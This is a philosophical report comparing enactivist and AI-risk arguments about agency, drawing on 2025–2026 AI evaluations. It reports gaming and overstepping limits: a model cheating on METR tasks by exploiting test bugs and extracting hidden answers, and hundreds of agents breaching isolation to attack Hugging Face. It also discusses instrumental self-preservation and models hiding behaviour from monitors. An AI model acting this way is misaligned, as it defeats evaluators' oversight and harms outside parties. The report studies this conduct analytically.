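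They use "autonomy" for the last capacity, so a driverless taxi has a lot of it. Barandiaran and colleagues use the word for an organisation that sustains itself, which the taxi does not do. Jaeger grants that software can have some autonomy in the first sense, but insists that it always acts on somebody else's behalf. People may therefore disagree about whether a machine is autonomous even when they agree about everything it does.

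On a view like Chai and Railton's, we can ask whether a broadly competent AI would need each capacity separately. The footbridge machine could hardly manage without representing the river, planning the work and learning from failed deliveries. It also needs a goal while it works, but a user can supply one. It needs independence from outside control only when nobody is available to help. The list of capacities does not include producing and sustaining itself.

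### Five cases

The table applies the 1943 definition of purpose and two of the 2009 conditions to five systems. It leaves out the asymmetry condition, which does little to separate them because all five change their surroundings in some way. Barandiaran and colleagues assess only the bacterium, and this report applies their conditions to the other four.

| System | Steers by feedback towards a goal? | Marks itself off as an individual? | Has its own norms? | Agent by the 2009 conditions? |
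|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes, on the board | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent with a week's task | Yes, during the task | No | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |

All five have a purpose in the 1943 sense, though they differ greatly in how far they look ahead. The thermostat, connected to a boiler, corrects only the present temperature. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of a game. The language-model agent might plan a week of programming, run tests each day and rewrite whatever fails.

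The first four verdicts differ because of where each system's standard comes from. A householder can turn the thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15, and it will work just as well. If engineers rewarded AlphaZero for losing, the same training could make it expert at losing. A user can tell the language-model agent to remove the feature it spent the previous week adding. But if a bacterium reversed its response to sugar, it would swim away from its food and might starve. The bacterium's goal can't be swapped in the same way, because the bacterium needs to reach it to survive.

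This difference has little to do with skill. The language-model agent can handle a far wider range of problems than the thermostat, but all three machines fail the 2009 conditions, while the bacterium meets them with a very small range. An enactivist can reply that none of the machines has full general competence, so the table doesn't refute the entailment claim. But it does show that a machine can become much more competent without coming any closer to meeting the 2009 conditions.

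The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues assess swims in a way that depends on its metabolism, but *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest. They leave open how to classify behaviour that helps an organism but comes from a mechanism that works independently of the rest of it, as a reflex does. If such behaviour doesn't count as agency, some of the swimming that enactivists offer as the simplest case of agency may not qualify.

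It is especially hard to say what the individual is in the case of a language-model agent. It might be the trained network, one running copy of it, or the network together with its scaffold and notes. People choose among these according to what they want to explain. A risk theorist can call whichever combination gets the work done the goal-directed system, whether or not it sets its own boundary.

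Besides the bacterium, the company is the only case that might count as an agent by both definitions. A bakery has to sell bread to pay its staff, and it needs staff to bake the bread. It replaces people who leave, and it will close if it loses money for long enough, so staying solvent looks like the bakery's own standard. But its owners choose many of its aims, the law defines its boundaries, and everyone who works there is already an agent. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the 2009 conditions don't mention being alive. She argues that they can be used to show that systems containing humans are autonomous agents, and that definitions based on intention can't. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right.

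If a bakery can qualify, a machine might too. A language-model agent that has to earn money to rent the computers it runs on, and stops for good if it can't pay, may have something like the bakery's need to stay solvent. Other people make the bakery's ovens, so Barandiaran and colleagues couldn't easily exclude the agent on the grounds that other people make and repair its computers. They might reply instead that an engineer set up the arrangement and could switch the agent to free computers, and it would then write the same programs just as well.

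## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

In 2023 Jaeger wrote that there had been "very little progress" since the 1950s on four of the seven abilities on his list: using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ill-defined situations and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. That same year, Soares observed that language models were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want anything, and he expected the two to change together. AI systems have since improved enough to test both statements, although many of the tests are now too easy for the newest models.

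### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then gives the tasks to the models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) published a table that included these estimates:

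| Model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

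These tasks are still short compared with building a footbridge. If a model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is equally likely to go wrong in every hour, it will finish a 40-hour task only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The estimates are also rough, because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, METR warned that the small number of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and a correction that month lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent.

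By June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended on how it counted the model's cheating. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

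The cheating makes competence harder to measure, but it is evidence about wanting in Soares's sense. A model that can't solve a problem as intended but finds another way to get its answer accepted is getting past an obstacle.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examines data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks in that work than METR's trend suggests, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026. The company data show real progress, but slower progress than METR's tests do. They are also more relevant to Soares's argument, which is about work that is repeatedly interrupted by surprises.

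### A game without instructions

METR tells a model what each task is, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to work out the task itself. The test consists of dozens of small computer games played on a grid of coloured squares. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they were designed not to resemble existing games. The player presses a key or selects a square and sees what changes. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The score also depends on efficiency. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level.

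The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it wants to test. It originally defined this as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions, guided by the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and by cues from its surroundings. But it also tells every model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model therefore has to work out what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to set winning as its goal. The people who took the test didn't have to find their own reason to win either, since the foundation paid them $5 for each game they completed.

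When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all the games, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

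The two set-ups used different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. OpenAI had already found that similar changes could help Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

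Astra did much better with the harness that let it remember its own reasoning, which suggests that at least some of the early failures came from a lack of memory. An enactivist might have taken the early scores as a sign that a system without concern can't work out what matters in a new situation, but Astra improved without being given anything new to care about.

Astra also made progress on another of Jaeger's four abilities, finding new ways to represent what one knows. While playing, it invented a shorthand for the objects in a game, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned. In a separate test, ARC Prize also let it write programs. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for fighting, predicting patrols and checking its predictions against what happened. Jaeger can object that Astra assembled these from its training material,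 but people also build new representations from what they have learned.

The test is less clear evidence of progress on ill-defined situations. The designers gave every game fixed rules and a definite way to win. They hid these from the player, but in Jaeger's terms the player is still in a small world. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence. The foundation had also warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and it believes something similar happened with earlier versions of the test. If it happened here, the games were more familiar to Astra than to people.

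METR has since tried tasks that are harder to define. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new results in November. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. To do this well, a model has to decide what is worth finding out. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

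So far, the evidence fits Jaeger's view better where nobody has written down what counts as success. But the way models are trained could also explain this. Developers improve them largely by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. That is easy for code and mathematics, but hard for a research idea that may take years to prove its worth. Models would therefore be weak at judgement even if judgement didn't require caring. If developers find a good way to give feedback on judgement, the gap should shrink if training is the problem, but much of it should remain if the problem is a lack of concern.

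### Preferences, effort and errors

A system can become more competent without becoming more goal-directed, so researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness separately. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences, as one would expect from Grace's argument about coherence. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question with the outcomes in the opposite order, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

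Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the parrot's average utility is 1 point higher than the other outcome's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of curves predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

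This fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences like the hotel assistant's. The rate would be 25 per cent for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

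These results are good evidence that larger models' answers form a more consistent pattern, but weaker evidence that the models satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. The models could answer only "A" or "B", so they could not indicate that two outcomes were not comparable. Mazeika and colleagues took the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. Thornley's test, which adds a dollar to one of two outcomes that a model chooses equally often, would be a better way to check this.

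The study also provides little evidence about whether the models pursue anything. A model may choose a parrot when asked what it would prefer, but do nothing to get one. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their values had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. They also found that models' values became more similar as the models got larger, probably because developers train them on much the same text. A model that has learned a stable picture of what people value could give consistent answers without wanting any of the outcomes.

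In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone gives it. They tested the abilities separately on subtasks, then worked out how well the model could do on a larger task if it used them fully. Suppose that acting at random would score 40 points on the larger task and full use of the model's abilities would score 100. A model that scores 85 has gained 45 of the 60 available points, so it is 75 per cent goal-directed.

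Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Encouraging a model to try harder made only a moderate difference. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and it differed from performance, since a very able model can do well without making full use of its abilities. These results count against a very tight link between competence and wanting, at least on tasks like these. Soares could reply that the tasks were far shorter than the ones he had in mind, but he should then expect models with longer time horizons to score higher on this measure.

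In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, a model that always says 13 has the same average squared error, 9, as a model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The first model's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. They use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance.

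Researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The failures scattered, whereas they should tend in one direction if a long task made a model pursue some unintended outcome of its own. The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

The results of Hägele and colleagues make consistent pursuit of an unintended goal a less likely explanation of the failures they measured. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, since a person can have settled opinions about which painting to save and still make a different mistake each time she fills in a tax form. It also doesn't refute Soares's claim that systems which succeed at long tasks want the outcome, because Hägele and colleagues studied errors.

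### Persistence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents failed in a similar way. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into software by using particular weaknesses. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs.

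The agents were trying to get their work to pass. They had found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check their method. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents identified it as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

This counts as wanting by Soares's definition, because hundreds of agents steered towards the same kind of result from different starting points and tried other approaches when one failed. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They adopted this as an instrumental goal because they thought it would help them pass.

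Where the goal came from matters for a prediction made in a comment on Soares's 2023 post. The commenter expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, without a general goal-directedness that carries over between situations. The commenter expected most agency to come from the scaffold that prompts the model, and was 85 per cent confident that if AI could write novels as good as ordinary published ones, it could do so while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. However, the commenter had no agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is. Another commenter replied that this was almost the entire disagreement.

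Much of the incident fits the prediction. The agents' goal came from the test they had to pass, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. In their main findings, Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' actions as attempts to pass the test and do not attribute to them any further plan for the world.

But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others. That is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own task, though agents that believed their chances were already ruined had less to lose. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had also cheated on METR's software tasks, so it seems to have a disposition to get a passing result on whatever test it faces. Jebari and Lundborg would call this disposition productive, because it can produce a new goal in every test. But the outcome it aims at changes with the task, so it is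 not a standing desire for the world to be a certain way.

The incident also bears on the phenomenologists' prediction that systems without concern do worst when they have to notice that a goal is no longer worth pursuing. A sensible employee with an impossible task would report the problem and stop, but many of the agents kept going for days. A human hacker who cares intensely about winning might do the same, so the failure doesn't show that concern was what the agents lacked.

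OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the company's product safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result held in other situations, it would show that a model can become more competent and better at staying within its limits without acquiring a life to lose. But OpenAI designed the test after the event and reported on its own product, so Astra's score of zero is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

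### Borrowed relevance

Enactivists can accept all these results and say that the models borrow their sense of relevance from people. The mathematician David Spivak makes a version of this reply in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). The first "computers" were people who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing described the mechanical part of their work so precisely that a machine could take it over, but left out their reasons for doing it. Spivak argues that those reasons still belong to whoever chooses the problem, starts the machine and judges the result. He compares a computer to a wire that carries current but has no voltage of its own.

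Spivak grants that machines can pursue the goals people give them, create subgoals and persist despite setbacks. He thinks they differ from people in what they do when a measurement stops tracking what it is supposed to measure. In his example, someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A nurse who cared about the patient would see that the measurement had become useless and would check on the patient directly.

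The cheating that METR found and the agents' efforts to satisfy a scoring system closely resemble the heartbeat machine. This is probably the best evidence for Spivak's view in the record of 2026. But people, who have concerns of their own, also cheat on exams and manipulate sales figures. Their concerns may be about their jobs rather than what the figures measure. As with the hotel assistant, understanding accurately what the task-setter wanted and being disposed to act on it might be enough to avoid this kind of failure.

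Spivak also says that, in his experience, language models do poor work unless he keeps checking on them. This claim about performance may not stay true as models improve. He doesn't think the limitation is permanent and expects someone to invent machines that care, which he calls "careputers", though he says he doesn't know how to specify what would make a machine want its servers to be all right.

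Another version of the reply is that models borrow their sense of what is relevant from human writing. ARC-AGI-3 tests this to some extent, because its games contain no language and the designers tried to make them unlike anything that existed, so a model can't look up what people have written about which coloured square matters. Astra still worked out what to attend to. It may have learned general habits of exploration from human texts or from training on other tasks, but a person playing a new game also relies on habits learned elsewhere. If such general habits count as borrowing, the fact that a model borrows doesn't show a limit on the situations it can deal with.

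The claim that people still choose most of the problems is harder to dispute. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, it added that people still set its research priorities. METR found something similar during eleven weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution accounted for most of the increase. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff said that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. They also saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Both findings are uncertain, and before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

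One would expect this division of labour if machines couldn't judge which problems are worth solving, but also if they could and their owners preferred to decide. METR's task of designing new tests is more informative because the models had to make that choice themselves and made it badly.

### What would count against each side?

A future model with nothing precarious or self-producing in it could provide strong evidence against the claim that general competence requires a life that can be lost. It would do so if it designed tests that METR's researchers wanted to use, chose research problems that experts later agreed were worth pursuing, and dropped a task when the reason for it disappeared, and if it did such things across many fields, including new ones. Enactivists could still call this mimicry, but they would no longer be disputing what the model can do. The results of 2026 provide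 only part of this evidence. Astra's games count against the view that a system without concern can't find its way in an unfamiliar situation, but the useless test designs leave open whether such a system can decide what is worth doing.

Conversely, suppose developers learned to give models good feedback on judgement and did so for several years, but the models still failed at tasks that required them to notice when a goal was no longer worth pursuing. If machines that had to maintain themselves succeeded at those tasks with similar training, the enactivist argument would look much stronger. Nobody has yet made that comparison.

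Soares's claim is harder to test in its original form because it is close to true by definition. A system would be a counterexample only if it finished long projects in a world full of surprises without steering towards the result.

The stronger claim, that competence at long tasks brings goals that persist from one task to the next and resist correction, is easier to refute. It would count against the claim if models completed months-long projects with many surprises and still stopped or changed direction whenever their users told them to. Researchers would have to test this when the models could resist and had no sign that anyone was watching, since METR warns that a model may learn to hide bad behaviour from its monitors. The claim would gain support if the same unrequested goal kept appearing across unrelated tasks, became more common as time horizons grew, and survived training intended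 to remove it. Agents have tried to get a pass by any means in more than one setting, but the evidence so far doesn't show that this habit meets the other conditions.

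## Do the two arguments support each other?

The two arguments do support each other, but less than the shared word "agent" suggests, and mostly in one direction. Enactivists conclude that any generally competent system has its own concern (C), while risk theorists conclude that any such system is goal-directed (G). An argument for one conclusion supports the other only if C and G are logically connected.

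| | Enactivists | AI-risk theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any situation contains indefinitely many facts, and a competent system must pick out the few that matter | Surprises keep disrupting long tasks, and a competent system must get past them |
| What this takes | An end that makes some facts relevant | An outcome to steer towards |
| Where the end comes from | The system itself, because it has something to lose | Training, a prompt or anything else |
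| Conclusion | C | G |

The two arguments are closest in the second row. The footbridge machine must recognise that the supplier's bankruptcy matters and the colour of his van doesn't, and it must then find other steel. It can't do either unless it is organised around getting the bridge built. Each argument leads to this conclusion, so each gives the other some support. But this goal could still be one that the town typed into a prompt. Enactivists go on to argue that the goal must be the system's own, a step that risk theorists don't need.

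### Does caring make a system goal-directed?

C does not imply G by itself. A football fan watching a match on television cares who wins but does nothing about it, and someone who is completely paralysed may care about a great deal but be unable to act on it. However, the entailment claim is about systems that can handle almost any problem. A system that also had concerns of its own would presumably use that ability to serve them, just as the fan gets up to fix the picture when it fails. Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity already includes a simple kind of goal-directedness, since an adaptive organism acts to stay alive.

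Organisms whose aims change are a harder test. A person's body normally keeps its temperature near 37 degrees, but an infection may raise the target to 39, so the person shivers at 38. Pacific salmon feed at sea for years, then stop eating, swim up a river, breed and die. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) points out that living things often alter their own control settings, sometimes on purpose, as when people change their habits.

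Soares's definition is consistent with all this. The salmon gets round rocks and waterfalls as persistently as it once hunted, so it is goal-directed in both periods, although its goal has changed. Natural selection favoured leaving offspring, but Soares warned against confusing what selection favours with what a creature wants, so leaving offspring need not have been the salmon's goal all along.

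Aims can also conflict. In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI-risk theorists, one commenter argued that human desires come from instincts that don't automatically fit together. Thinking about something in different ways can produce opposite desires. A nurse wants an extra night shift when she thinks about the money, but not when she thinks about her children. Once she has accepted the shift, she will still find a way to get to the hospital during a rail strike.

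For a generally competent being, then, C probably implies G, but only in a weak sense. Such a being will steer towards something most of the time, though it needn't have one lasting goal that governs everything it does.

### Does goal-directedness bring caring?

The inference in the other direction fails. Someone could turn the footbridge machine against the bridge by editing its program, and nothing would have gone badly for the machine. Risk theorists mostly don't claim otherwise. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes an endnote in which Bostrom says that a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seems irrelevant to the concerns of his book.

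An enactivist could object that the footbridge machine is imaginary, and that anything able to get past every kind of obstacle would have to care. That may be true, but the reason would be that only a caring being can tell what is relevant. This is the enactivist argument again, and Soares's argument gives it no further support.

The gap is easy to miss because "for its own sake" can mean two things. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, meaning the goal's sake. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips, for example, doesn't make them to sell them. Enactivists say that food matters to an organism for its own sake, meaning the organism's sake, because the organism will die without it. A machine could have the final goal of making paperclips even if nothing were good or bad for the machine.

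Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches both conclusions in one argument. Like Soares, he starts from surprises. He argues that because nobody can specify a task completely and the world is unpredictable, even a robot waiter must come up with sub-goals on the spot. He infers that the waiter needs "self-motivation to pursue internally-generated goals", and that its motivation must grow out of basic drives such as self-preservation, as an animal's does.

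The robot waiter has to think of fetching a mop when somebody drops a glass. It generates that goal only in the sense that nobody told it to, and the clean floor is still for the restaurant. The idea that the waiter must act for itself comes from Minai's definition, in which general intelligence is an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". He also argues that an agent without a sense of self-preservation couldn't succeed in a hazardous world. A waiter that kept falling down the stairs would fail, but it could avoid them just as well in order to keep serving customers.

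### How much is the agreement worth?

If two independent arguments each favour the same claim 3 to 1, together they raise its odds from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If they support two unrelated claims, each claim reaches only 75 per cent.

If a competent system with its own concern is always goal-directed, the enactivists' claim implies the risk theorists' claim. That leaves three possibilities: both claims are true, only the risk theorists' claim is true, or neither is. Suppose a reader starts by giving each possibility one chance in three. Suppose also that the enactivist argument triples the weight of the first possibility, and the risk argument triples the weight of the first two.

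| | Before either argument | Enactivist argument only | Risk argument only | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence requires own concern | 33% | 60% | 43% | 69% |
| Competence requires goal-directedness | 67% | 80% | 86% | 92% |

The enactivist argument raises the probability of the risk theorists' claim from 67 to 80 per cent, because if competent systems care, they are also goal-directed. The risk argument raises the probability of the enactivist claim slightly, but only by making it less likely that both claims are false. It gives no reason to think that competent systems care rather than merely steer towards goals, so in this example it could never by itself raise the probability of the enactivist claim above 50 per cent, however strong it became.

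The arguments are also not entirely independent, though these figures assume they are. Both rely on the example of human beings, who along with other animals are, as Minai says, the only general intelligence that exists. Dreyfus and Haugeland wrote about people who are hungry or embarrassed, and Soares wrote about hunters who run out of prey. In people, competence, persistence and caring occur together, so the human case can't show which depends on which.

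A reader should count this shared evidence only once. Suppose that in each argument the human case multiplies the odds by 2 and everything else multiplies them by 1.5. Two such arguments for the same claim would raise even odds to 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the arguments shared no evidence.

### Could caring supply the missing preferences?

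Even if the conclusions differ, one argument might provide a premise that the other lacks. Coherence arguments, for example, begin with a creature that has preferences and don't explain why a competent machine would have any. If enactivists are right, every competent system has preferences, because some things are good for it and others are bad.

This would also help with Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose a mouse prefers the barn to the hedge, the ditch to the barn and the hedge to the ditch. Each run uses energy, so the mouse will starve if it keeps going round. An observer can write down a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly this series of runs. But the mouse's body provides a standard that doesn't depend on the observer, and by that standard the runs are bad for it. The hotel assistant has no such standard, so somebody else has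 to judge whether it wasted the $3.

Caring wouldn't be enough for the coherence argument, though. A mouse needs food, water and sleep, but the enactivist account doesn't imply that it can rank every combination of them on one scale. In Thornley's example, the owner of the Fabergé egg cares about both the egg and the album without ranking them, so caring doesn't make a being an expected utility maximiser. Ranking the mouse's options by its chance of survival may not work, because salmon and self-sacrificing parents don't always choose the option most likely to keep them alive.

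Borrowing the premise that every competent system cares also makes most of the coherence argument unnecessary. Every such system would already have goals in the weak sense, so the coherence argument could only add a prediction about how those goals will change. Enactivists would also restrict the premise to beings with something to lose. Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to predict the behaviour of any sufficiently capable machine, including one that merely pursues the goals its makers assigned. A risk theorist who relies on caring to supply the preferences can no longer predict anything about that machine.

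### Could staying switched on supply the missing stake?

Enactivists have the opposite difficulty, since they need something to be at stake for a system and software seems to have nothing to lose. Cannon quotes two passages that together suggest a remedy. Russell writes that nobody has to build self-preservation into a machine, because it is a useful sub-goal for almost any objective. Thompson writes that an organism's concern is "to keep on going". If every goal-directed machine tries to keep going, perhaps each has a stake in its own existence, in which case G would imply C after all.

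Enactivists answer that a means to an assigned end is not a need. Suppose the café has lost power, and Russell's robot can get the coffee made only by connecting its own battery to the coffee machine, which will ruin the robot. A waiter can carry the cup, so the robot needn't survive to deliver it. If the robot judges its options by coffee alone, it will hand over the battery, because its survival counts only as a means to getting coffee for someone else.

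*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from its having standards of its own. A program that learns from labelled examples has neither, because correctness depends only on labels that people provide. Reinforcement learning makes evaluation part of what the agent does, but people still specify its goals in advance. A robot that protects its off switch can likewise evaluate its behaviour, but it lacks standards of its own because people specified its goals. Cannon adds that a machine takes in energy as a cell does, but relies on others to maintain it.

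This answer works against Russell's robot, but it would be weaker against a machine for which a means had become an end. A miser first saves money to buy things and later wants the money itself. Likewise, a system trained on thousands of tasks might learn to keep itself running because doing so nearly always helped, and then continue even when this no longer served an assigned end. Enactivists couldn't dismiss this self-preservation just because training had produced it, since natural selection produced the bacterium's responses. They would have to say that the system still doesn't produce its own parts, so their argument would depend entirely on autopoiesis.

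There is also some doubt that goal-directed machines will generally try to preserve themselves. The proposed route from G to C requires that they all do, so Thorstad's criticism of the arguments for instrumental convergence is relevant here too. Engineers could instead build self-preservation in. According to *Interoceptive machine framework*, giving machines internal variables to keep in balance can make them more robust, whether or not this amounts to real autonomy.

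Kiefer thinks even a built-in drive of this kind would miss what is essential to caring. A machine could have an objective that penalises its own destruction, and would then in a sense want to survive. It could also consider replacing that objective, but it would have to judge the replacement by the one it already had. He argues that living things can change their aims more deeply, because random fluctuations in their bodies are part of how they think and act. Digital hardware suppresses such fluctuations so that the program runs exactly as written. He compares software to a sign made of flaming letters, where the message depends entirely on the shape of the letters and the fire would burn just as well in any other shape.

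He therefore denies that agency is fundamentally a drive to preserve oneself at any cost, and the example of the salmon suggests he is right. His explanation, that a simulated agent always has a fixed lowest level it cannot rationally change from inside, is more doubtful. People can't change the physical laws their neurons obey either, yet they still change their aims, so a fixed lowest level doesn't show that everything above it is fixed.

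### Who finds the problem?

The two sides also disagree about which part of a task takes intelligence. Russell's robot starts with its problem, fetching the coffee, and the risk theorist asks how well the robot will solve it. The risk theorist is assuming that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the instrumentality thesis.

Cannon thinks this assumption explains why AI safety researchers keep trying to state the objective better. A machine that only solves problems may solve the one it was given and miss the one people had in mind. A machine told to solve climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. Russell's machine starts out unsure what people want, which is meant to avoid this problem. Cannon replies that Russell has moved the specification up a level, because people still specify that the machine should find out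 what they want. The machine may act cautiously while it is unsure, but nothing guarantees that it will come to understand them better.

His own argument starts from the being that has the problem:

1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant for it.
2. What is relevant for it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.

A cell must let some molecules through its membrane and keep others out. It has this problem because it is a cell, not because it was given a task to solve. Heylighen likewise says that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs. He considers the story of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values.

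The two approaches differ partly in emphasis. Cannon calls them compatible and says he isn't criticising the problem-solving definition of intelligence. *Measuring the Machine* uses his paper to argue for different tests, of whether a system notices what is relevant as the context changes. Someone from either tradition could run such a test.

The real conflict is over whether a system could find problems while serving someone else's goal. Suppose a town asks a machine to make life better for its residents. The machine studies the town, notices that older people on the east bank have stopped seeing their friends, and proposes a footbridge, so it has found both the problem and the solution. Cannon could answer that the word "better" specified almost nothing, and that the machine must have shared the residents' sense of what matters to fill in the rest. But the machine, like the hotel assistant,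 might have had an accurate picture of that sense without sharing it.

### Can a machine question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon's objection to the standard argument for existential risk rests on the same difference. They accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, but only if it has general intelligence. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, but only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

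They attribute the difference to how much of the world a system can take into account. A chess program considers only the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts beyond the board, such as its need for electricity or its ability to manipulate its opponent. But people who consider more than the board sometimes see that winning isn't the point. An adult playing a small child may lose on purpose so that they both enjoy the game.

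Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved Go program. Risk theorists expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to conclude that it should keep its promises, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. If the program can work out that the off switch is relevant, they see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether its goal is good.

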